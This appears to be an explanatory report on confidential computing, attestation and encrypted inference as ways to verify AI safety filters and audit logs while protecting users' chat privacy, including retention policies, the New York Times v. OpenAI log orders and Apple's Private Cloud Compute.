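# Confidential Computing and Privacy-Preserving Checks on AI Use

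## What governance checks need to know about users

Confidential computing means processing data inside a protected part of a processor, whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Cloud companies sell it to customers who want to rent computers without having to trust the company that runs them. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil already run AI services on such hardware, and researchers in AI governance have begun to ask whether it could also help check how AI is used. A company that offers a powerful AI model sets rules about who may use it and for what, and regulators want proof that those rules apply to every use. Protected hardware could check each use against the rules, prove that the checks ran, and release only a short result, so nobody would have to read the conversations.

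At present, the proof comes mostly from users' conversations. AI companies keep prompts and answers for a time, scan them with software and have people read some of them. Whether they need to do this depends on how much information about a user a check needs to work.

### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a chat app on a phone, the app encrypts the question and sends it to a server. Software there confirms that the account is valid, queues the request and may fetch relevant earlier messages or documents. The server then passes the assembled text to the inference engine, the program that runs the model to generate an answer. ("Inference" means running a finished model, as opposed to training one.) The model may use an outside tool, such as a web search, before the answer returns to the phone. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*,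 calls the code path from prompt to answer the inference pipeline and notes that a request may make several hops between servers, any of which can affect the user's privacy.

Four parties have an interest in this path. The user sends the prompt. The provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, offers the model to users. The operator runs the machines and may be the provider or a cloud company such as Amazon. An auditor is any outsider who wants to confirm that the provider follows its rules, whether a regulator, a treaty inspector or a private group.

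Provider and operator need separate names because a user can be protected from one but not the other. In an example of Gloria Z's, a person rents protected hardware from Amazon to host a personal assistant bot, and checks that the machine runs exactly the software they chose. Amazon cannot see the bot's data. But the bot uses Anthropic's model Claude, so it sends its prompts out of the protected machine to Anthropic, which can read them.

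Ordinary encryption leaves a similar gap. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI promises strong encryption "in transit" (on the network) and "at rest" (on disk). This stops someone who taps the line or steals the disk from reading the data. But an ordinary server has to hold the prompt in memory in readable form while the model works on it, and whoever controls the server can copy the text at that point.

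### Three checks and the data each one needs

Access control decides whether a request may reach the model, based on a rule such as an age limit, a list of approved organizations or a ban on a particular customer. To apply the rule, the software needs to know that the requester is entitled to use the model, but not the requester's name or question. Gloria Z suggests that the pipeline could accept a signed approval from a separate authorization program, or a cryptographic proof from an outside identity checker that a person is old enough. Neither the provider nor an auditor would then have to connect an identity with a conversation.

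A safety filter examines the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks or flags harmful material. It usually relies on a safety classifier, a program (often itself a language model) that labels text as allowed or harmful. The filter must have access to the content, but for a single message it needs that access only while labeling the text, and it rarely needs to know who wrote it. Misuse spread over many requests is harder to detect, because software can find it only by comparing messages over time. Anthropic gives this reason for its *Covered Models* policy, under which it keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default.

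An audit log lets an outsider confirm later that the other two checks ran. It needs to record the time, the model, the filter version and the outcome, but not the text of the chat. In Gloria Z's version, which doesn't need the text either, the software also records the computing resources each run used. At regular intervals, it adds a summary to a transparency log, a public record that the provider can add to but can't alter without detection.

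Providers commonly collect a good deal more. OpenAI tells developers who use its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) that its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and that it keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days, but may keep chats for up to five years, with identifying details removed, if the user has agreed to their use in training. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also lists usage information, log files, cookies and any content the user was providing when an error occurred.

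Part of this collection is for debugging and product improvement, not for enforcing rules. But because the text is already stored in readable form, reading it is the easiest way for an auditor to get evidence of enforcement.

### What "monitoring" covers

Arguments about monitoring often run together four acts that carry different risks.

Automatic processing means that software takes in text and computes something from it. Every AI service does this, since the model is such software, and a safety classifier adds one more pass. Companies' privacy assurances often cover access by staff but not automatic processing. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* explains that even where employees cannot see the data, software the company wrote has to unlock and read it to scan it, wherever the data is stored.

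Storage leaves a copy after the user has received the answer. That copy could later be read by people and for reasons that nobody anticipated when the user typed the message.

Most users would probably object first to staff reading their conversations, and many do not know that it happens. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked internal documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones. Their job was to rate the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI could improve them, not to catch misuse. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Anthropic describes stricter rules for chats that it retains for safety purposes: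 no employee can read them by default, a small group of approved reviewers may open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records every access.

Disclosure means that the text leaves the company, for instance because a court demands it or an intruder steals it.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to keep prompts and answers once it has processed a request. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI extends this promise to eligible API customers. It also says that its personnel cannot review their content and that it does not train on enterprise data unless the customer opts in. ZDR therefore rules out most storage, and with it most reading and disclosure, but it allows automatic processing, and OpenAI's safety systems still evaluate each interaction. OpenAI also keeps images that the software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for a person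 to review, because the law requires it to report such material.

Separating the four acts allows a testable working definition of "mass surveillance". A system amounts to mass surveillance if, across a whole population of users, it does all of the following: gives someone content they can read, links that content to a person, keeps it, and lets its holder search it for any purpose. A classifier that labels a message and keeps no record of it does not qualify, because it leaves nothing to search. An archive of chats filed under account names does qualify if the company may query it as it likes, even if the company has not misused it so far. A 30-day abuse log lies in between. It holds readable content, usually tied to an account, and only the provider's own policy limits what staff may search it for.

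The definition is disputable, because one could argue that scanning everybody's messages is surveillance even if no person ever reads them. But it does capture the specific danger of stored chats, which is that they can be used for a new purpose after the user has written them.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement over its use of their articles to train its models. In January 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting chat logs, which might contain evidence. The magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, at first refused to order OpenAI to keep all the logs, and instead asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymize them. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

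By May OpenAI still had not told the court whether it would take such steps without an order. On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might have required it to erase. Wang declined to reconsider a few days later, according to a timeline in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025).

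OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists those affected by the court's preservation order: users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. OpenAI would normally have removed their deleted chats within 30 days. The court clarified that the order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise. API customers with ZDR agreements were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their prompts or answers.

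The duty lasted until September 26, 2025. The two sides negotiated its end, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved their terms on October 9 in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts associated with web domains the publishers had identified. Later that month, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the remaining data, from April to September 2025, and only to meet legal obligations.

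Other orders in the same case went beyond storage and compelled disclosure. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) lists three safeguards Wang had relied on: a cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting the parties' use of the material. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs as well, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The lawsuit was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling (a decision without a full trial) in November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20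 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

None of this meets the working definition of mass surveillance, because the court restricted both access and purpose, and the logs it ordered OpenAI to hand over were de-identified. But the episode is good evidence that a provider does not fully control how long it keeps chats or what happens to them. Users who pressed "delete" were relying on a company policy that a court could suspend. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer whom Bloomberg Law quoted in *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), thought a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected so much. Maatman and colleagues, by contrast, advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product line, because courts will expect it.

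ZDR held up well in this case, but it too is a promise, because customers cannot directly check that logging is off.

### Enforcing rules on the process

Gloria Z's June 2026 essay, by contrast, is mainly about how countries could verify an agreement to restrict dangerous AI. Gloria Z counts the erosion of privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst ways such an effort could fail, and suggests that "the framing of verifiability vs privacy is perhaps a false dichotomy". Gloria Z wrote the essay in the Technical Governance Fellowship of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and it does not necessarily reflect the institute's views.

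The central proposal is to require all inference runs to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging, and then verify that the machines work that way. An auditor would inspect how the system handles data without inspecting the data itself. Gloria Z compares this approach, called process-level enforcement, to building a robot that can lift no more than five kilograms, which limits the harm it can do even if its safety training fails.

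Verifying a process remotely requires some standard cryptography. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash, so a hash can identify a piece of software. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. A digital signature also uses a key pair. The holder of the private key computes the signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

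The protected processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The auditor compares that hash with the hash of a program whose code the auditor has reviewed. A user's app can make the same comparison, then encrypt the prompt so that only the program inside the protected hardware can decrypt it. A court could still order the provider to install software that keeps everything, but this would change the hash, and any app that checked it would detect the change.

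Gloria Z's economic argument also depends on the similarity between the user's check and the auditor's check. Companies already have a commercial reason to prove to customers that a service is private, and governance could reuse most of what they build. An auditor would have to add to it, since in Gloria Z's plan the auditor must confirm that the hardware reports truthfully, that the software is correct and follows the agreed policy, and that no computing power is running the model somewhere else without the checks. The essay calls the last of these a gaping hole in the plan.

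The scheme's privacy also depends on reviewing the software. The hardware can establish which program ran, but not whether that program protects users' privacy. It would attest just as reliably to a program that permanently stored every conversation.

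## How a processor proves which code it is running

Whoever controls an ordinary server can copy prompts from its memory. Cloud servers run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor allocates memory to the virtual machines and can read what they store there, so an administrator or intruder who controls the hypervisor can read it too.

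A trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of a processor, should keep even the hypervisor out. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, adopts an industry consortium's requirement that the TEE be "attested", meaning that the hardware can prove to someone far away what it has loaded. Without that proof, keeping the hypervisor out would be of little use, because the operator could load a program into the TEE that writes every prompt to disk.

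### Shutting the operator out

The most basic protection is isolation, in which the hardware prevents access to certain areas of memory. Arm's TrustZone, for example, splits memory into two "worlds" and blocks access to the secure one.

Server processors also encrypt data in memory. A processor's cores sit on one chip and most of its memory on others, so data constantly travels between them. As Gloria Z explains, the processor generates a key when it starts, encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it on return. The key stays in protected registers (tiny stores inside the processor) that no software can read, however privileged. The hypervisor still allots memory and passes network traffic along, but it can read only ciphertext. It can still track which addresses a program uses and when, and some attacks exploit these patterns.

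An operator who cannot read the memory might still tamper with it, for instance by restoring an old encrypted block after the program has changed it. According to Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware is meant to detect this too. It also disables debugging tools inside the TEE, such as breakpoints and performance counters, which would let an outsider watch or alter the program as it runs.

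### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Code built into the chip starts the firmware, which sets up memory and devices. The firmware starts the bootloader, which loads the kernel (the core of the operating system). Applications such as the inference engine can run only after that. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next before handing over control. This hash, called a measurement, can cover settings as well as code.

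The hardware accumulates the measurements in a special register, using the rule

new = H(old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means writing two values one after the other. Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it. A malicious kernel could therefore record false measurements for the programs it loads, but it could not remove the entry that the bootloader made for the kernel itself.

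A toy version shows how changing one setting changes the final register value. Every value has two digits, and H joins its two inputs into a four-digit number and returns the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The settings file's measurement is 25 when chat logging is off and 26 when it is on.

| Item loaded | Measurement, logging off | Register | Measurement, logging on | Register |
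|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Kernel | 17 | 43 | 17 | 43 |
| Settings file | 25 | 57 | 26 | 58 |
| Inference engine | 70 | 47 | 70 | 50 |

In the third row, for example, 4325 leaves a remainder of 57, and 4326 leaves 58. The inference engine is identical in both runs, but the final value is 47 in one and 50 in the other, so anyone who expects 47 will notice the change.

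The toy hash is easy to cheat. An operator who wanted logging on could look for an altered inference engine with the measurement 67, because 5867 also leaves a remainder of 47. A real register holds hundreds of bits, so nobody can feasibly find altered software that produces the expected value.

### From the chip's key to an encrypted prompt

The register is useful to a remote user only if the value they receive has not been forged. To prevent forgery, the manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into each chip. That key certifies one or more attestation keys, which the hardware uses to sign its reports. The manufacturer also supplies a chain of certificates, each certifying the next key, from its own well-known root key to the key that signed the report. Without that chain, Gloria Z notes, a user would know only that some key had signed the hash.

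An attestation is a report of the measurement, signed by the hardware, that a distant party can check. A typical exchange between a user's app and a TEE goes like this:

1. The app picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The program inside the TEE generates a key pair and asks the hardware for a report that includes the nonce and a hash of the new public key.
3. The hardware adds the measurement and details of its own firmware, then signs the whole report.
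4. The app follows the certificates to the manufacturer's root key, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
5. If everything matches, the app encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the new private key can read it.

The nonce prevents replay, in which an operator saves a good report, installs different software and keeps handing out the old report. Including the public key stops an operator from passing on a genuine report from an honest TEE while giving the app the operator's own key.

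Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a working prototype of such a chat in *Mind the Trust Gap*. Checking the processor and the graphics chip added two to six seconds at the start of each conversation. After that, encrypting and decrypting the messages took only milliseconds. The prototype also puts a counter in each message so that an attacker cannot resend or reorder messages. This protection is separate from keeping the attestation fresh. The prototype ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where part of the virtual machine's code was closed. Users could verify that code's hash but not inspect what it did, so they still had to trust Microsoft.

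Attestation can also control access to secrets stored outside the TEE. A service may keep its data encrypted on disk and leave the decryption key with a key management service, a separate system that stores keys and applies rules about who may have them. When the TEE starts, it sends its report to the key management service, which releases the key only if the measurement is on an approved list. Software with one altered setting would start normally but would not receive the key.

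AI companies can also use key release to protect their models. A model consists of billions of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. With key release, a company can send encrypted weights to a cloud provider and be confident that only approved software will decrypt them. The design guide from Pattern Labs and Anthropic treats protecting the weights and protecting users' data as independent goals, and a service may do one without the other. When a company advertises that its model runs in a TEE, users therefore still need to find out whether the TEE protects their data, the company's weights, or both.

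### One program or a whole virtual machine

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single application and treats the operating system around it as untrusted. This limits the size of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. But early TEEs such as SGX had little protected memory, and developers had to write programs specially for them.

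AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization-Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) instead protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. This kind of TEE is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Existing software runs in CVMs with few changes, and Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent them out.

A CVM is more convenient than SGX but harder to review. Besides the program itself, which is all an auditor has to understand with SGX, the auditor has to consider the kernel, the system services and every setting that could open a way in, because a flaw in any of them could expose the prompt. A CVM is still the fairly clear choice for AI services, since an inference engine depends on a large stack of drivers and libraries that would be hard to fit into a single protected program.

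### Bringing in the graphics chips

Large models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the same operation on many numbers at once. A GPU has its own cores and memory, which the main processor's encryption doesn't cover. If the TEE protected only the main processor, every prompt would leave it in readable form on its way to the GPU.

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. In its confidential mode, it starts in a locked state, turns off profiling tools that could leak data, and signs its own attestation with a key unique to the chip. The main processor runs a CVM and sets up an encrypted connection with the GPU, so someone who taps the wires between them gets only ciphertext. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases the keys for that connection only after the attestation chain passes its checks. The user's app can then ask for two attestation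 reports, one from the Intel or AMD hardware and one from the NVIDIA hardware.

Confidential computing was harder with several GPUs. The biggest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for 80 billion parameters at one byte each. Providers therefore spread a model over many GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over fast direct links, and those results can reveal the conversation. The 2025 design guide excluded the security of these links from its scope. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that Google's cloud offered the confidential H100 only in a machine type with one GPU.

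The next generation, Blackwell, removes much of this obstacle. Asad and Grunseid ran models on up to eight Blackwell B200 GPUs in one machine, with encryption on the NVLink connections between them. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight could hold nearly 1.5 trillion one-byte parameters if nothing else needed the space. That is enough for many large models but probably not the very largest. Protecting models that span several machines remains an open problem. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between machines, which they consider structurally harder to protect.

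### How much slower protected models run

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and tokens per second is the usual measure of speed. The table compares confidential mode with ordinary operation of the same hardware. A batch is a group of requests that the GPU handles together.

| Hardware | Model | Workload | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
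| One H100, AMD SEV-SNP | 3 billion parameters | 256 tokens in, 48 out, average over batches of 1 to 128 | 22% in queries per second | Biderman and colleagues |
| One H100, AMD SEV-SNP | 32 billion parameters | Same | 0.3% in queries per second | Biderman and colleagues |
| One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% in tokens per second | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% in tokens per second | Wang and colleagues |
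| Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Mostly generating text | About 1.5% in throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Mostly generating text | About 3% in throughput | Asad and Grunseid |

(Wang and colleagues print 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models, because they divide by the slower speed. The table divides by the normal speed.)

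The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at full speed in confidential mode. Most of the extra time on a single GPU goes into communication with the main processor, which sends the GPU a stream of small commands. Asad and Grunseid found that one command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with encryption. They then imitated one step of text generation, which involves about 181 commands. When the processor sent the commands one by one, the step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode as it did normally. When the processor recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as one unit, called a CUDA graph, the step took 4% longer.

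Small models tend to lose more performance because the overhead per command is roughly fixed and they do less arithmetic between commands. This may also explain the poor result for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

Measurements conflict on how batch size affects the overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NVIDIA's H200, found that the overhead shrank as batches and inputs grew. Asad and Grunseid's account of the mechanism predicts the same. But Biderman and colleagues saw the overhead rise significantly at batches of 32 and above. This may be because their software was an early prototype.

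A user is more likely to notice the wait before the first word than a small loss of throughput. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, that wait grew by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for the Qwen model. The Qwen model also reached its maximum load at around 32 simultaneous requests rather than 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point for similar machines.

The figures of 1.5% and 3% look much better, but they come from carefully tuned software, and both authors work for the company Confidential.ai. The same paper reports slowdowns of 35 to 39% on a single B200 with a popular inference engine as shipped, and less than 1% after patches and full use of CUDA graphs. In an early run, one workload appeared to slow down by 16% when the true figure was 2%, because a previous test had left the GPU in a bad state. On current hardware, a provider can probably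 expect to lose a few percent of its capacity if it tunes its system carefully, but could lose a third if it doesn't. Training slows down more, by 10 to 13% on eight GPUs, because the GPUs have to exchange far more data.

### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation proves that a genuine chip, in a known mode and with known firmware, loaded software with a particular hash. If the attestation contains a fresh nonce and the software's public key, it also proves that the user is now communicating with that software.

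The attestation report doesn't show whether the code is any good, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the hash in the report. Public logs of released software exist to help with that.

The measurement also describes the software as it was when it was loaded. If a program later downloads and runs a script, or an attacker exploits a bug in the program, the register may not change. Reviewers therefore have to look for every way unmeasured code or settings could enter a running system. For example, a configuration file that the program fetches from the network after startup could turn on logging without changing the attestation, unless the program measures that file too.

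Nor can a report from one machine show that the provider isn't running the same model on another machine without the filters.

Finally, all of this depends on trusting the chip manufacturers. If a chip's signing key leaks, whoever has it can forge reports for software that never ran, and known attacks on the hardware make this a real risk. Biderman and colleagues describe their own assumption as "in Jensen and Lisa We Trust", after Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, the heads of NVIDIA and AMD. That may be acceptable to a company protecting its customers' data, but it would be harder to accept for two rival governments checking each other's compliance, since the leading chip designers are American.

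### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can protect a computation without requiring trust in the chip. The best-known method for private inference is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot decrypt. For example, a user can encrypt the numbers 3 and 5 and send them to a server. The server adds the encrypted numbers without learning either one, and the user decrypts the result to get 8. A fully homomorphic scheme also allows multiplication and an unlimited number of steps, which is enough to run a language model.

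In *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, Kun (2026) describes what homomorphic encryption guarantees, drawing on experience with Google's tool for converting ordinary programs into encrypted ones. Unless someone breaks the cryptography, the computer running the program never gets "even a single bit of information" about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between.

Computing on encrypted data is slow. Most recent work on language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs many numbers into one ciphertext and computes on all of them at once, with small rounding errors. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) explains that a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications. The server then has to refresh it in an operation called bootstrapping, which is slow and adds further error. Models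 also contain functions that CKKS cannot compute directly, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, list approximating these functions among the main technical challenges and judge existing systems to be "far from practical deployment".

Academic measurements from late 2026 support this. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) ran the small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on H100 GPUs. Its optimizations cut the number of bootstraps per generated token from 11,751 to 1,072. Processing the prompt still took 4,630 seconds, and each generated token took another 544, so a ten-token reply would take more than two and a half hours.

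*MOAI* (2026) gives GPU times for Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters in 32 layers. For an input of one token, the operations it lists take a total of about 24 seconds per layer, or nearly 13 minutes for the whole model. Three quarters of that time goes into multiplying encrypted numbers by the weights of the model's largest matrices. Bootstrapping takes only about a seventh, so faster bootstrapping alone would not be enough for a model of this size.

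### Belfort's encrypted chatbot

On November 30, 2026, the Belgian start-up Belfort released Bel-0, a chatbot that runs Llama 3.1 8B entirely under homomorphic encryption. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, announced it as a research preview that anyone can try. Bel-0 runs on eight B200 GPUs, the same number that Asad and Grunseid used for a model nearly thirty times as large.

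Bel-0 generates 1.7 tokens per second. According to Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, that is about 20 times the speed of the best academic prototype and about one seventieth of the same model's speed without encryption. The first token arrives after 4.8 seconds, and a 100-token answer takes about a minute. The approximations do little harm to the output. Over about 304,000 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model in 0.028% of cases.

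The cost is a bigger obstacle than the wait. Belfort estimates that Bel-0 could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar if several users shared a GPU, which the preview does not yet allow. Faisal gives 5.6 million tokens per dollar for the same model without encryption. At those prices, the encrypted version costs 2,000 times as much, although Faisal's article also includes a figure of "more than 600 times".

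Belfort's *Current limitations* lists the preview's other limits. A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together at most 513. Each conversation is limited to one question and one reply. The server needs about 45 gigabytes of special keys for every secret key, so a service with a million users would have to store about 45 million gigabytes if each had their own key. To avoid this, all users of the preview share a single secret key, and Belfort has published the seed used to make it. Anyone who intercepts a message can therefore decrypt it, so Belfort tells people to send only test data. The shared key is a choice made for the preview, as testers have already run the system with their own keys.

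Even so, Bel-0 is about twenty times as fast as the best academic prototype, which needed about 12 seconds per token. At 1.7 tokens per second, it could already sort or summarize short confidential records overnight, although the 2025 design guide dismissed homomorphic encryption as too immature for AI inference. Belfort plans a 27-billion-parameter model for 2027 and hopes that by 2029 dedicated chips will make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house. These are a company's goals for its own product, but the speed gain so far makes them worth some attention.

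### Shared secrets and proofs of inference

Secure multi-party computation divides trust among several servers. Each server receives a random-looking share of the data and can learn nothing from that share alone. To hide the number 7, a user could send 52 to one server and 55 to another, with both servers counting modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits). To hide 5, the user could send 81 and 24. The first server adds its shares and gets 33, and the second gets 79. Adding these results gives 112, or 12 modulo 100, which is the sum of 7 and 5.

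The guarantee holds only as long as the servers do not pool their shares, so independent organizations need to run them. Additions take little computation, as in the example, but multiplications require the servers to exchange messages. A language model performs billions of multiplications per token, so the network between the servers limits the speed. Biderman and colleagues wrote of existing privacy techniques in general that they either degrade quality or run several orders of magnitude slower than normal inference.

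A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An AI provider could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular output without publishing the model's weights. An auditor could then confirm, without trusting any chip, that the provider had not swapped in another model or skipped the safety filter. But the provider has to know the prompt to run the model and build the proof, so the method on its own gives users no privacy from the provider. It also slows inference by several orders of magnitude, or a factor of at least hundreds, according to Gloria Z.

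### Why services choose hardware

Companies build on TEEs mainly because they slow models down far less than computing on encrypted data does. Well-tuned hardware protection slows a 229-billion-parameter model by a few percent, while the fastest encrypted chatbot runs a far smaller model at one-seventieth of its normal speed.

Governance adds a second reason, because it needs both privacy and proof. Belfort acknowledges that its server could run a different model from the one the user asked for and still return a valid ciphertext. An auditor would have the same problem with a safety filter, since encryption alone does not show that the filter ran. If the filter did run under encryption, its verdict would also be encrypted, and only the user could read it. The provider would have to add a way to decrypt only the verdict, plus a zero-knowledge proof that the filter had run on the real prompt,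 and both would add overhead. A TEE can decrypt the prompt, apply the filter, release a one-word result and attest to the program it ran, all at nearly normal speed. However, everyone involved has to trust the company that made the chip.

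## How a chat service can prove it cannot read the chats

Someone who rents a protected machine to run their own program knows which measurement to expect because they built the program, but someone who asks WhatsApp to summarize their unread messages doesn't. Attestation lets the WhatsApp user's phone confirm which software is running, but not whether that software keeps a copy of the messages.

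A user can rely on attestation only if outsiders can inspect the software and the user's app can confirm that it has reached the software they inspected. The service also has to block the ordinary ways text leaves a server, such as through an administrator's login or an error log.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a design post written before the launch of the service of that name, sets five requirements:

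- The service uses personal data only to answer the request, and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Technical barriers enforce this, so that it doesn't depend on staff following a policy.
- Nobody has special access to a running machine, even during an outage.
- An attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system.
- Researchers can verify all of this, and can confirm that the software they studied is the software in use.

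Meta, which owns WhatsApp, adopted much the same list for its own service.

### Publishing and logging the software

A company can publish its source code, which people can read, or the finished program, which is harder to read but is what runs. If it publishes only the source code, reviewers can't tell whether the running program came from it. Building the same source twice often produces slightly different files with different hashes, for example because the build tools insert the time. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who builds the program gets an identical file and can compare its hash with the one in the attestation.

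Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever controls the build or breaks into the build machine could add a function that reveals users' data, even if everyone behaves well before that step. Where reproducible builds aren't practical, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or running a program that a third party has built and vouched for.

Even a company that publishes its software could give researchers a clean version and run a different one for certain users. A transparency log is meant to prevent this. The company enters the hash of every release in the log, and the user's app refuses to send anything to a server whose measurement is not there. The company could still write software that stores chats, but it would have to enter that software's hash in the log, which is permanent and public.

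The app is a weak point in this arrangement. Apple, Google and Meta each write the phone software that connects to their service, so an update could remove the check. Researchers can at least examine an app on their own phones, which is much easier than examining a distant server.

### One request through Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device first builds a request containing the prompt, the name of the model and some settings. It then gets a list of available servers from Apple's load balancer, the program that distributes work among them.

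This first contact contains almost nothing about the user. A relay run by another company forwards it, so Apple doesn't see the device's network address. A single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate, but Apple cannot link the credential to the person who received it. The device indicates roughly which model the request needs, and the load balancer returns a short list of servers that are likely to be free.

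The device checks each server's certificate and compares the server's attested measurement with the public log. It encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key so that only servers that passed both checks can recover it. The load balancer and other machines along the way forward the ciphertext but have no key to decrypt it.

The server's private key is stored in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips that prevents anyone from copying the key. The server decrypts the request and runs the model. It can run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and nobody can add to the approved list while the machine is running. This prevents the server from running an unapproved script downloaded after startup.

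Apple built the servers without the tools that administrators normally use to log in remotely or inspect a running program. With those tools, an engineer making an emergency backup could copy user data by accident, and criminals often steal administrators' passwords to get this kind of access. The servers also have no general-purpose logging system, and only records whose format Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the machine.

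After sending the answer to the device, the program deletes the request's data. The server also periodically recycles the areas of memory that handled user data, in case any remains. The encryption keys for the server's disk are random and never saved, so a restart makes anything written to the disk unreadable.

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might still break into a few servers. To limit the damage, it lets only a small subset of servers decrypt each request. Suppose there were 1,000 servers and each request went to a random 10. An attacker who controlled one server could then decrypt about 1% of requests, but could not choose whose. To make tampering harder, Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the server arrives at the data center.

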